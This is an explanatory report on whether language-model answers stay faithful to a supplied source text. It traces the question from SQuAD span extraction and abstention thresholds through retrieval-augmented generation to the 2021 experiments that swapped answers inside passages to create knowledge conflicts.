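# Faithfulness of language model answers to a supplied source text

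## What it means for an answer to be faithful to a supplied text

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People often give one a document, such as a contract, a news report or a page of search results, and ask a question they want answered from it. An answer is faithful to that supplied text, or source, when the source supports every claim in the answer. But a model also has a great deal of information from its training, and it can answer from that instead, whether or not the document addresses the question.

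A hypothetical shoe shop has an unusual returns policy, which reads in full: "Customers may return unworn shoes within 21 days of delivery. The shop refunds the price as store credit." Many other shops allow 30 days and refund the customer's card, and a model's training data will have included many policies like that. The shop's help page passes its policy to a model, and a customer asks how returns work.

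The model might write, "Send the shoes back unworn within 21 days of delivery and you will get store credit." The policy supports all of it. It might write, "You have 30 days, and the money goes back to your card," which contradicts the policy twice. Or it might write, "You have 21 days and will get store credit. Keep the original box, because the shop needs it." The days and the credit are right, but the requirement to keep the box comes from other shops' policies, and this two-sentence policy neither supports nor contradicts it.

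Then the customer asks who pays the return postage. The policy doesn't mention postage, but the model replies, "The customer does." That may well be true of this shop, but the model cannot have got it from the policy. A faithful reply would have been that the policy does not cover postage. Researchers call such a reply an abstention and generally don't penalize models for it. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels replies such as "this question cannot be answered" as free of hallucination, the usual word for fluent text with no basis. A model that abstained on every question would be perfectly faithful, but it would not be useful.

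Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) named two of these failures in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader could not infer from it. The 30-day answer is intrinsic, and the box and the postage are extrinsic.

### What counts as support

The definition can be put formally. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, break an answer *a* into its separate claims and write *R* ⊨ *c* when a reference *R* gives sufficient evidence for a claim *c*. Their reference is the short answer key of a quiz-style dataset, but the notation works just as well for a document *D*:

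*a* is faithful to *D* if and only if *D* ⊨ *c* for every claim *c* in *a*.

A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful. Contradiction, written *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, is a stronger condition than lack of support. If a document is consistent, every claim it contradicts is also unsupported, but many unsupported claims, such as the one about the shoebox, do not contradict it.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a test for "sufficient evidence". The reader puts "According to the source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says his first solo album was released in November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the paragraph never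 gives his age, because readers can work it out from the two dates. Maynez and colleagues likewise count paraphrase and inference as faithful.

Rashkin and colleagues also consider a less clear case, in which a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. So even a strict judgment of support relies on a little outside knowledge, and two careful people can disagree over whether a claim is inferred from the source or adds to it.

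### Faithful and correct

Factual correctness is the agreement of an answer with the world, whatever the source contains. An answer can be faithful without being correct, or the reverse. Suppose the shoe shop moved to a 30-day return window last week but still gives store credit, and nobody has updated the page that the model receives. Four possible answers to a customer who asks how returns work then compare as follows on faithfulness and correctness.

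| | Correct about the shop | Wrong about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the page** | "You get store credit." | "You have 21 days." |
| **Unfaithful to the page** | "You have 30 days." | "The money goes back to your card." |

Both answers in the bottom row come from what the model has learned about shops in general, and one happens to be right. Someone who graded only against the shop's real rules would give that answer full marks without learning whether the model had used the page. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell, even though the claim is true.

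The two labels are clearest when a grader applies them to single claims. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, does this for models that describe a neighborhood from a short data sheet, and illustrates the scheme with a made-up passage about central Paris. Perez counts the passage's figure of over 90 restaurants as a misreading, because the sheet lists 79. The area's location in the Marais counts as sound recall, because it is correct but doesn't appear in the sheet, and the mention of three metro stations counts as a hallucination, because the sheet has no information about metro stations. A single mark for the whole passage would not show that its two errors have different causes and probably need different remedies.

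Models that answer well from memory are also not always the ones that answer well from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen commercial models on long answers drawn from a supplied document and, separately, on short factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 came fourth from memory, with 57.1%, and fourteenth on documents, with 36.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth from memory, with 30.7%, and second on documents, with 69.9%. Because the two tests use different questions, a model's two percentages are not directly comparable, and the change in rank is more informative. These 2025 models have successors, but there is no obvious reason why the two abilities should have become more closely linked since.

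Researchers in this field use "factuality" inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that some use it for agreement with the world and others for agreement with the source. The second use makes it a synonym of faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues use it for both, with a qualifier to distinguish them. In this report, "faithfulness" means agreement with the source and "correctness" means agreement with the world.

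### Where a model's memory comes from

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, word fragments and punctuation marks. To make a base model, developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

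Facts end up in a model's weights without anyone entering them, because they help the model predict text. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what a model can state from its weights alone. A supplied text is instead part of the input. It does not change the weights, and it has no effect on the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

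A base model continues text, which does not always mean answering a question. Given the shoe shop's policy and a customer's question, it might produce an answer or five more customer questions, since web pages often contain lists of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe predicting the next token of a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To address this, they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models with a three-step method, and some version of it became common practice.

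Training began with instruction tuning, in which people wrote good responses to requests and the model trained on about 13,000 such prompts. Next, people ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 more prompts, the second model scored its answers, and training made higher-scoring outputs more likely. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. None of these steps is specific to documents. Whether they make a model keep to a source depends on what the people who write and rank the responses prefer, and on how often the prompts include a source.

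Developers can also change what goes into the input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages and the model writes its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a retriever to score them against a question. A second component, the generator, then wrote an answer from the question and the best five or ten chunks. With *x* for the question, *z* for a passage and *y* for the answer, one version of their system computes

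p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Each passage makes some answers more probable than others, and it counts for more the better it matches the question.

The formula doesn't stop the generator from using its memory, though. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system got 11.8% right among the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, but the system must have relied a good deal on memory. Lewis and colleagues list this as an advantage over systems that can only copy an answer out of a passage, which would have scored zero on these questions. For the shoe shop it would be a fault, because the system would also answer from memory when a customer asks who pays the postage and the shop's text doesn't say.

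The two cases differ in the task. Ouyang and colleagues call a task closed-domain when the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input, as in summarizing an article or answering from a document. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a corresponding distinction between errors. Closed-domain hallucinations are information a model adds when instructed to use only the given text, and open-domain hallucinations are confident falsehoods about the world that are not tied to a particular text.

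Maynez and colleagues argued for a less strict standard, under which a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true and improves the summary. They pointed to a system that correctly added the year 2016 to a report on the London mayoral election. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. Those were the systems of 2020, and a model that recalls facts better will add more true information. That strengthens the case for allowing such additions when a reader only wants a good summary, but not when the reader needs to know what the document contains.

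### When it matters which one the model uses

A model's memory and the supplied text usually agree, and then the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To tell them apart, researchers use knowledge conflicts, in which the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. They often create these conflicts deliberately. Fouilhé and colleagues, repeating experiments that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, give models the statement that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. If the model answers "London", it has used the text. Such passages are much odder than what a search engine normally returns, and Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cautions that outright conflicts are rare in text that a system has actually retrieved.

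Whether or not they are rare, conflicts between a supplied text and what the model learned in training occur where documents are most useful. A firm's contracts, a patient's notes and a small shop's returns policy were probably never in the training data, so a model answering from memory is guessing from similar documents. The guess will be most wrong where the document is most unusual, and people tend to ask because of those unusual details.

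Facts also change after training ends. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflict between a prompt and a model's memory. Argentina were football world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model whose training data ends before that match still has Argentina as champions in its weights. Fouilhé and colleagues use this example to explain why developers usually want a model to follow the supplied text over its memory. Lewis and colleagues made the same point in favor of retrieval, because replacing the document index with a newer one can change the system's answers without new training. This works only to the extent that the generator follows the retrieved documents.

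A reader may also need to check an answer. If every claim rests on an identified passage, the reader can check it against that passage, which isn't possible when the model supplies a claim from memory, even a true one. The reader can also decide how far to trust whoever wrote the passage. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source out of their definition and treat it as something to assess separately.

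A model should not always follow the supplied text. An attacker can plant false statements in a web page for a model to read and repeat, and Fouilhé and colleagues want models to resist this. Augenstein thinks the question of when supplied text should override memory is underexplored. Particular tasks require faithfulness, but it is a poor general rule for deciding what to believe.

Language models are commonly thought to rely on memory over a supplied text unless they have been trained specifically to use documents. Augenstein makes a milder version of this claim, writing that studies indicate language models often ignore the context they receive because it can conflict with what they learned in training. The usual explanation is that a base model learns only to produce probable text, and what it learned in training seems probable to it, so it is less likely to follow a document that contradicts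 its memory. If this is right, base models should mostly repeat what they remember when a name or number in a passage has been altered, and training on instructions should make them follow the passage more. A base model that readily followed altered passages would be evidence against this account, as would an instruction-tuned model that followed them less than its base model did.

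## From copying a passage span to writing an answer, 2016 to 2020

In the late 2010s, the leading systems for answering questions about a passage picked a first and last word in the passage and returned the text from one to the other, called a span. Because they copied their answers instead of writing them, they could not state a remembered fact that was missing from the passage.

The best-known dataset for such systems is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. To find the answer, "gravity", a system has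 to connect "causes" with "under".

Spans are also easy to grade, and researchers settled on two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and words such as "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "21 days" and the system returns "within 21 days", two of the answer's three words are in the reference, and it contains both reference words. Its F1 is therefore 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, but its exact match is zero. The first model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD had an average F1 of 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people.

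### How a system picks a span

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe a simple and very successful version of the method. BERT is a Google model that learned to fill in blanked-out words in books and English Wikipedia. It reads the question and the passage together and turns each word *i* into a list of numbers, the vector *T<sub>i</sub>*, which reflects both the word and its surroundings. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which can be smaller than words.) To make BERT select spans, Devlin and colleagues added only two more vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends. The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

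P<sub>i</sub> = exp(*S* · *T<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*S* · *T<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over every word in the passage. The same formula with *E* gives the probability that the answer ends there. Training raises the probabilities of the start and end that the crowdworker marked. To answer a new question, the system adds the start score *S* · *T<sub>i</sub>* to the end score *E* · *T<sub>j</sub>* for every possible span and returns the span with the highest total, provided that the end does not come before the start.

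The shoe shop's returns policy can serve as the passage: "Customers may return unworn shoes within 21 days of delivery. The shop refunds the price as store credit." Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the system produces these invented scores:

| Span | Start score | End score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days" | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| "21 days of delivery" | 6 | 4 | 10 |
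| "within 21 days" | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| "store credit" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The system returns "21 days". If every word that does not begin one of these spans has a start score of zero, the formula gives "21" a 91% probability of starting the answer.

The policy has 18 words, so it has 171 possible spans, and "30 days" is not one of them. BERT cannot return those words here, no matter how often 30-day returns policies appeared in its training text. Its training can still affect which span it selects, because the vectors come from weights learned on other text.

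This is a weaker guarantee than faithfulness. If the customer asks who pays the return postage, "The shop" might get the highest total, with 3 for the start and 4 for the end, ahead of "Customers", with 3 and 2. The system would then return "The shop". Those words are in the policy, but nothing there supports the claim that the shop pays for postage. A system that must always return a span cannot answer this question faithfully.

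### Learning when to give no answer

The original SQuAD did not penalize systems for failing to check that the passage supported their answers, because its questions came with answers in the passage. A system only had to select the span that seemed most related to the question, as Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know*. To address this, they created SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original answerable ones.

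Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look answerable. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that prohibited hunting certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The unanswerable question is, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system that looks for the name of a law near the word "treaty" will probably return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

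The best of three existing systems scored an F1 of 85.8% on the original SQuAD and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5%. For both systems and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoys the crowdworkers had in mind. Program-generated unanswerable questions were much easier to detect. The best F1 on each of two versions of the dataset that used them was at least 15 points higher than the best on SQuAD 2.0's development set.

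SQuAD 2.0 gives systems a reason to abstain, because an abstention on an unanswerable question earns full marks and any other reply earns nothing. Nearly half of the test questions have no answer, so a system that always abstained would have had an F1 of 48.9%. Compared with that, 66.3% was a poor result.

BERT's method for abstaining needs hardly any new machinery. Every BERT input begins with a special marker, and Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as a span that starts and ends on that marker. With *C* for the marker's vector, its score is

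s<sub>null</sub> = *S* · *C* + *E* · *C*.

In training, the marker is the correct start and end for every unanswerable question, so the system learns to give it a high score when nothing in the passage fits. The system returns its best span only if that span's score exceeds s<sub>null</sub> + τ, where τ is a threshold the developers choose.

In the postage example, the best span scored 7. If the marker's start and end scores are 4 and 5, s<sub>null</sub> is 9, and with τ at zero the system abstains. With τ at −3, the score a span must beat drops to 6, and the system returns "The shop" again. Devlin and colleagues set τ to the value with the best F1 on a development set where half the questions were unanswerable. How readily the system abstained therefore depended partly on the mix of questions in the test, and a shop whose customers mostly ask about things its policy covers might want a different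 setting.

BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 83.1%, and by 2020 the best system had reached 93.0%, above the human score. Systems can exceed the human score because it comes from crowdworkers' majority votes, and about 7% of a sample of "unanswerable" questions turned out to have answers. At least on this test, models had learned to abstain when a short passage did not contain the answer, after training on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions.

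### Generation removes the constraint

A generating model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can be anything in its vocabulary. For a document *D*, a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

p(*y* | *D*, *q*) = Π<sub>i</sub> p(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *D*, *q*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>i−1</sub>).

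The document makes some tokens more probable and others less, but it rules none out. "30 days" is now a possible answer to the question about the shoe shop, and its probability depends on how strongly the policy affects the model's output. But unlike a span selector, a generating model can answer "yes" or "no", rephrase a clause, or combine two sentences that are far apart.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported an early test of how well a base model could read without further training. The model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next token on about 8 million web pages. It was given documents from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text, along with the conversation so far and a cue to write the next answer. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the model saw no worked examples of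 the task. GPT-2 scored an F1 of 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on CoQA's set of at least 127,000 questions and answers. A system based on BERT was already close to the human score of 89.

Radford and colleagues looked at some of GPT-2's answers and concluded that it often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document, though they give no count. Span selectors had the same weakness, which is why SQuAD 2.0 includes wrong answers of the right type as decoys. This failure differs from answering from memory, because a model that picks the wrong name from the document is still using the document. Earlier exposure to the documents also explains little of GPT-2's score on CoQA. About 15% of CoQA's news articles were in its training data, but Radford and colleagues estimate that this overlap added only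 0.5 to 1 point overall.

GPT-2 did worse at summarizing. Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, as people do online before a short summary, and had the model continue the text. The results looked like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. They scored 21.4 on average on the standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Three sentences copied at random from the article, which could not introduce such errors, scored 21.0.

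### Answering with no passage at all

The same models could also answer questions without a passage. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly this way, measured by exact match, while systems that searched for documents and extracted an answer got between 30% and 50%. GPT-2 assigned high probability to some wrong answers, including 59% to California as the largest US state by land area.

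Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, took this much further with T5, a Google model that had learned to restore missing stretches of web text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on one task, using questions paired with short answers. They left out the documents that came with the questions and called the task closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam. Since the input held only the question, any correct answer had to come from the model's weights.

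Larger models answered more questions correctly without a source text. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, exact match rose from 29.1% for the smallest T5, with 220 million weights, to 50.1% for the largest, with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. On Natural Questions, the best closed-book score was 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best system that retrieved text. On WebQuestions, a smaller set drawn from web searches, T5 scored slightly higher, at 42.8% against 42.4%.

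These figures probably understate how many questions T5 could answer correctly. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of its answers to Natural Questions that exact match had counted as wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Twenty were correct but phrased differently from the reference answers, and another 20 were correct answers that the references had left out. For example, T5 named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, but the only accepted answer was "florida". The other 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a particular article. After correcting for these cases, they estimated T5's accuracy at 57.8%.

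They also acknowledged drawbacks. When T5 was unsure, it "hallucinates realistic-looking answers", and nobody could trace an answer to a source or correct an individual fact in the weights. Their set-up did nothing to discourage guessing. T5 trained only on questions that had answers, and exact-match scoring gave an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. Researchers later blamed this kind of grading for teaching models to guess.

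### GPT-3 with and without a passage

OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, made fine-tuning look less necessary. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports its few-shot performance, where the input contains several solved examples of a task and the weights are unchanged. The following percentages compare its results, with and without a passage, to those of fine-tuned systems of the time.

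| Test | Passage supplied to GPT-3 | Measure | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No | Exact match | 71.2 | 60.5 (T5, no passage); 68.0 (with retrieval) |
| CoQA | Yes | F1 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC | Yes | F1 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | F1 | 69.8 | 93.0 |

Later models have scored far higher on these tests. At the time, GPT-3 answered quiz questions from memory better than a fine-tuned system that could search Wikipedia, but it scored lower than the fine-tuned systems on every test that came with a passage. This might suggest that GPT-3 was better at recalling facts than at reading a passage.

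However, the evidence for that is weak. TriviaQA was GPT-3's best closed-book result. It scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, against the retrieval system's 44.5%, and 41.5% on WebQuestions, against 45.5%. The passage-based tests also have conventions that a fine-tuned system learns from thousands of examples and GPT-3 had to pick up from a handful. QuAC imitates a student questioning a teacher, whose replies are spans in a particular format. SQuAD 2.0 requires a system to abstain on half of its questions, so one that always abstained would score about 50. GPT-3's score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 59.5 with no examples to 69.8 with several, which suggests that part of its difficulty was with the form of the task.

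CoQA is probably the best guide of the three to whether GPT-3 could read, because its answers are free-form. Many of its questions depend on a particular document and on what the speakers have already said (one is simply "Why?"), so it seems unlikely that a model could score 85 mostly from memory. GPT-3 was a base model, not trained to follow instructions or keep to a source. So by 2020 there was some evidence that base models use a document when they have one, at least when it contains information they could not get otherwise.

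These tests could not show whether a model would use the passage or its memory of the training data when both had an answer. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, as did much of BERT's training text. GPT-3's developers tried to remove the test questions and passages from its training data, but a bug left some of them in, so some correct answers may have come from memory.

### The first retrieval-augmented systems

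The retrieval-augmented systems of 2020 had the same gap in their evaluation. Three of them were REALM, DPR and the system that Lewis and colleagues built. All three searched for passages by comparing vectors. In DPR's version, which Lewis and colleagues adopted, one copy of BERT turns the question *x* into a vector *q*(*x*), another turns each passage *z* into a vector *d*(*z*), and

p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(*d*(*z*) · *q*(*x*)),

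so the search favors passages whose vectors point in a similar direction to the question's.

REALM and DPR still extracted an answer span from the passages they retrieved. Lewis and colleagues replaced the span selector with BART, a generative model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, REALM scored 40.4% by exact match, DPR 41.5% and the generative system 44.5%. Dropping the span constraint therefore did not lower the score, and may have raised it, because the generator could use facts learned in training when the retrieved passages lacked the answer.

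Exact match compares an answer with a reference without checking the retrieved passages. Training did not directly account for the passages either. For each question *x* and reference answer *y*, it reduced −log p(*y* | *x*), making the reference answer more probable, so the generator did not need a passage if its weights already held the answer. The human evaluation also measured correctness. Judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from the retrieval system and one from BART alone, and found the retrieval system's more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. A clue counted as factual if trusted outside sources could confirm it, whether or not the retrieved passages did.

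One example from Lewis and colleagues shows a system mixing passage and memory within a single sentence. The system was writing a clue about Ernest Hemingway from five passages, one of which mentioned his novel *The Sun Also Rises*. That passage strongly influenced the start of the title, but its influence then faded. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the opening words "The Sun" with no passage, it completed the title. The model had apparently used the passage to start the title and its memory to finish it. Because the finished title was faithful to the passage, no score would have shown that the model needed the passage only for the first part of the title.

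Swapping the documents gave a better test of grounding. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. The system correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, but only 4% with the 2016 copy. A system that answered from memory would have done about equally well with either copy, so the answers here depended largely on the retrieved passages.

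The result came from a favorable case, though. A model of BART's size had probably learned only weakly who led most of these countries, and the passages were ordinary Wikipedia text, with little in them that would make the model depart from them. The result also doesn't show what a model does when a passage contradicts something it has learned well. Researchers tested that in 2021 by swapping the answers inside the passages, and found that generative models often answered as if the passages hadn't changed.

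## The swapped-answer experiments of 2021

A simple way to test whether a system uses its passages is to give it the wrong ones. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ran this test on their own system, which led a public leaderboard at the time. The task was ELI5, a set of questions (such as how jellyfish function without brains) and users' paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, a retriever found seven Wikipedia paragraphs, and a generator with 486 million weights wrote an answer from them. The generator had first learned to predict the text of about 28,000 books published before 1919. Krishna and colleagues then fine-tuned it on some 270,000 ELI5 questions, with the retrieved paragraphs in the input.

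For the test, they left the trained generator as it was and replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. Very little changed:

| | Retrieved paragraphs | Random paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human answers (ROUGE-L) | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| Share of the answer's nouns and numbers found in the retrieved paragraphs but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer (27% were ties) | 40% | 33% |

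The middle row is the most striking. The generator in the right-hand column received random paragraphs instead of the retrieved ones, yet its answers shared almost as many words with the retrieved paragraphs as answers from the generator that did receive them. People had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. When Krishna and colleagues let the generator vary its wording more, people preferred the answers from random paragraphs, by 37% to 31%.

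ROUGE-L alone would have been poor evidence, because repeating the question five times scored 20.0, while the retrieval-augmented system that Lewis and colleagues built scored 16.1. For about 23% of the questions, the retriever found a page that annotators had marked as relevant. On those questions, the generator scored 23.74 with the retrieved paragraphs and 23.91 with random ones, so a bad retriever doesn't explain the result.

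Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that most of the validation questions, which were supposed to be new to the generator, repeated training questions. Of the 300 they checked, 81% had a paraphrase in the training set. When asked how to protect electronics from solar flares and given only random paragraphs, the generator recommended a Faraday cage. It probably learned this from other ELI5 answers, since it is unlikely to have learned it from old novels. The second reason is that the Reddit answers had little to do with the retrieved paragraphs. Only 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in the answers appeared in the paragraphs but not in the question, so copying from the paragraphs would rarely have helped the generator reproduce the training answers.

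If that is right, the generator learned to ignore documents during fine-tuning, and a model without that fine-tuning might not ignore them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, tried a similar test on two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, using 271 ELI5 questions. Relevant documents changed both models' answers much more than random documents did. Annotators found that the documents fully supported 85% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote when given relevant documents, compared with 22% of those it wrote without any documents.

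### Swapping the answer

A random passage usually doesn't suggest an answer to the question, so this test can't show what a model does when a passage contradicts the model's memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages to create such contradictions. They used software to find questions whose answer was a named entity, which they defined as a person, place, organization, date or number. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset's other answers.

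One question in the experiments is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The passage begins, "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." The altered copy replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", but the model answered "Germany" with either passage.

The model was usually T5, which Roberts and colleagues had used to answer questions without a passage. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it on Natural Questions to act as a reader, the part of a retrieval system that produces the answer. In training, each question came with a retriever's top passage. In the test, they skipped the retriever and gave the reader a passage known to contain the answer, first unaltered and then with the answer swapped. They kept only the questions the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, so the difficulty of a question could not explain a wrong answer after the swap.

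They then sorted the answers to the altered passages into three groups: the original answer ("Germany"), the substitute ("Taiwan") and anything else. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of original answers and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

*M* = *p<sub>o</sub>* / (*p<sub>o</sub>* + *p<sub>s</sub>*).

Suppose a reader answers 100 altered passages and gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others. Its ratio of original answers to original and substitute answers combined is 20/70, or 0.29, which leaves out the 30 other answers. A reader that gave 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 others would have the same ratio, although it rarely gave the answer in the passage.

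Answers that were neither the original nor the substitute were common. For one of the Natural Questions ratios, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote shares of 17% original and 47% substitute. The ratio is therefore 17 out of 64, or 27%, and it leaves out the other 36% of answers.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers. Eight were an original or substitute answer that strict matching had missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Five were different answers that were also correct, seven were unrelated pieces of the passage, and 19 appeared nowhere in the passage. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (actually "the crazy chicken"), and the reader answered "the oiled bird". Such an answer can only have come from the model's weights, yet the ratio does not count it as memory. If the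 sample is typical, about 17% of all answers were invented in this way, as many as repeated the original. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, though it is useful for comparing how strongly two readers tend to repeat a learned answer.

Some of the instability also came from the editing itself. When the program replaced a name with an equivalent one, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", there was no conflict, but the reader still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. People also did worse on the swapped passages, picking out the intended answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals.

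### What made readers fall back on memory

The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data. It was 27.1% for development questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles that was not used to train this reader, it was 9.3%. The remembered answers in these experiments therefore came mostly from the question-answer pairs used in fine-tuning. T5 had also learned many facts from web text before fine-tuning, but these seem to have replaced the passage's answer much less often.

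The low figures may have another cause. Longpre and colleagues checked that the reader could answer each question with the passage, but not whether it could answer without it. A reader that has never learned an answer cannot fall back on it, so it will score a low ratio however poorly it follows the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2026 when they measured what their models could recall with no conflicting statement in the prompt. The smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test set, so their near-zero rate of remembered authors did not show that they were following the text.

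Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of model size by fine-tuning versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters (weights). On training questions and on development questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of leveling off. This is to be expected, since a larger model can store more of its training answers. The pattern held up reasonably well across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues later tested. The rank correlation between a model's size and its tendency to give the remembered answer was 0.53, though it varied a good deal between model families.

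The evidence on popularity is less clear. When the answer was a person, Longpre and colleagues tried substitutes ranging from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models followed the passage more often when the substitute was famous, but only on questions close to the training data. By contrast, in experiments on capital cities that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, models were more likely to give the capital they had learned in training when the substitute was better known.

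When an absurd substitution put a name in place of a date or a number, the reader models still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This lowers faithfulness, but Longpre and colleagues point out that it could give some protection against obvious falsehoods planted in a document.

The most practically important factor was the quality of the training passages. Longpre and colleagues trained a series of readers on passages from progressively lower in the retriever's ranking, so that fewer of them contained the answer. Readers whose training passages contained the answer less often had a higher ratio in the test, even though every reader received a relevant passage there.

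This happens because training rewards the reference answer whatever the passage contains. Suppose a training example asks how long customers have to return shoes and gives "21 days" as the correct answer, but the retriever has supplied the shop's page about gift cards. The model can produce "21 days" only by storing it in its weights. After many examples like this, it has learned a lot of answers and also that the passage is often no help. If the passage is the returns policy instead, the model can learn to copy from it. Readers trained only on passages containing the answer had the lowest ratios, but Longpre and colleagues note that the leading systems did not train this way, because finding such a passage for every question takes a lot of resources.

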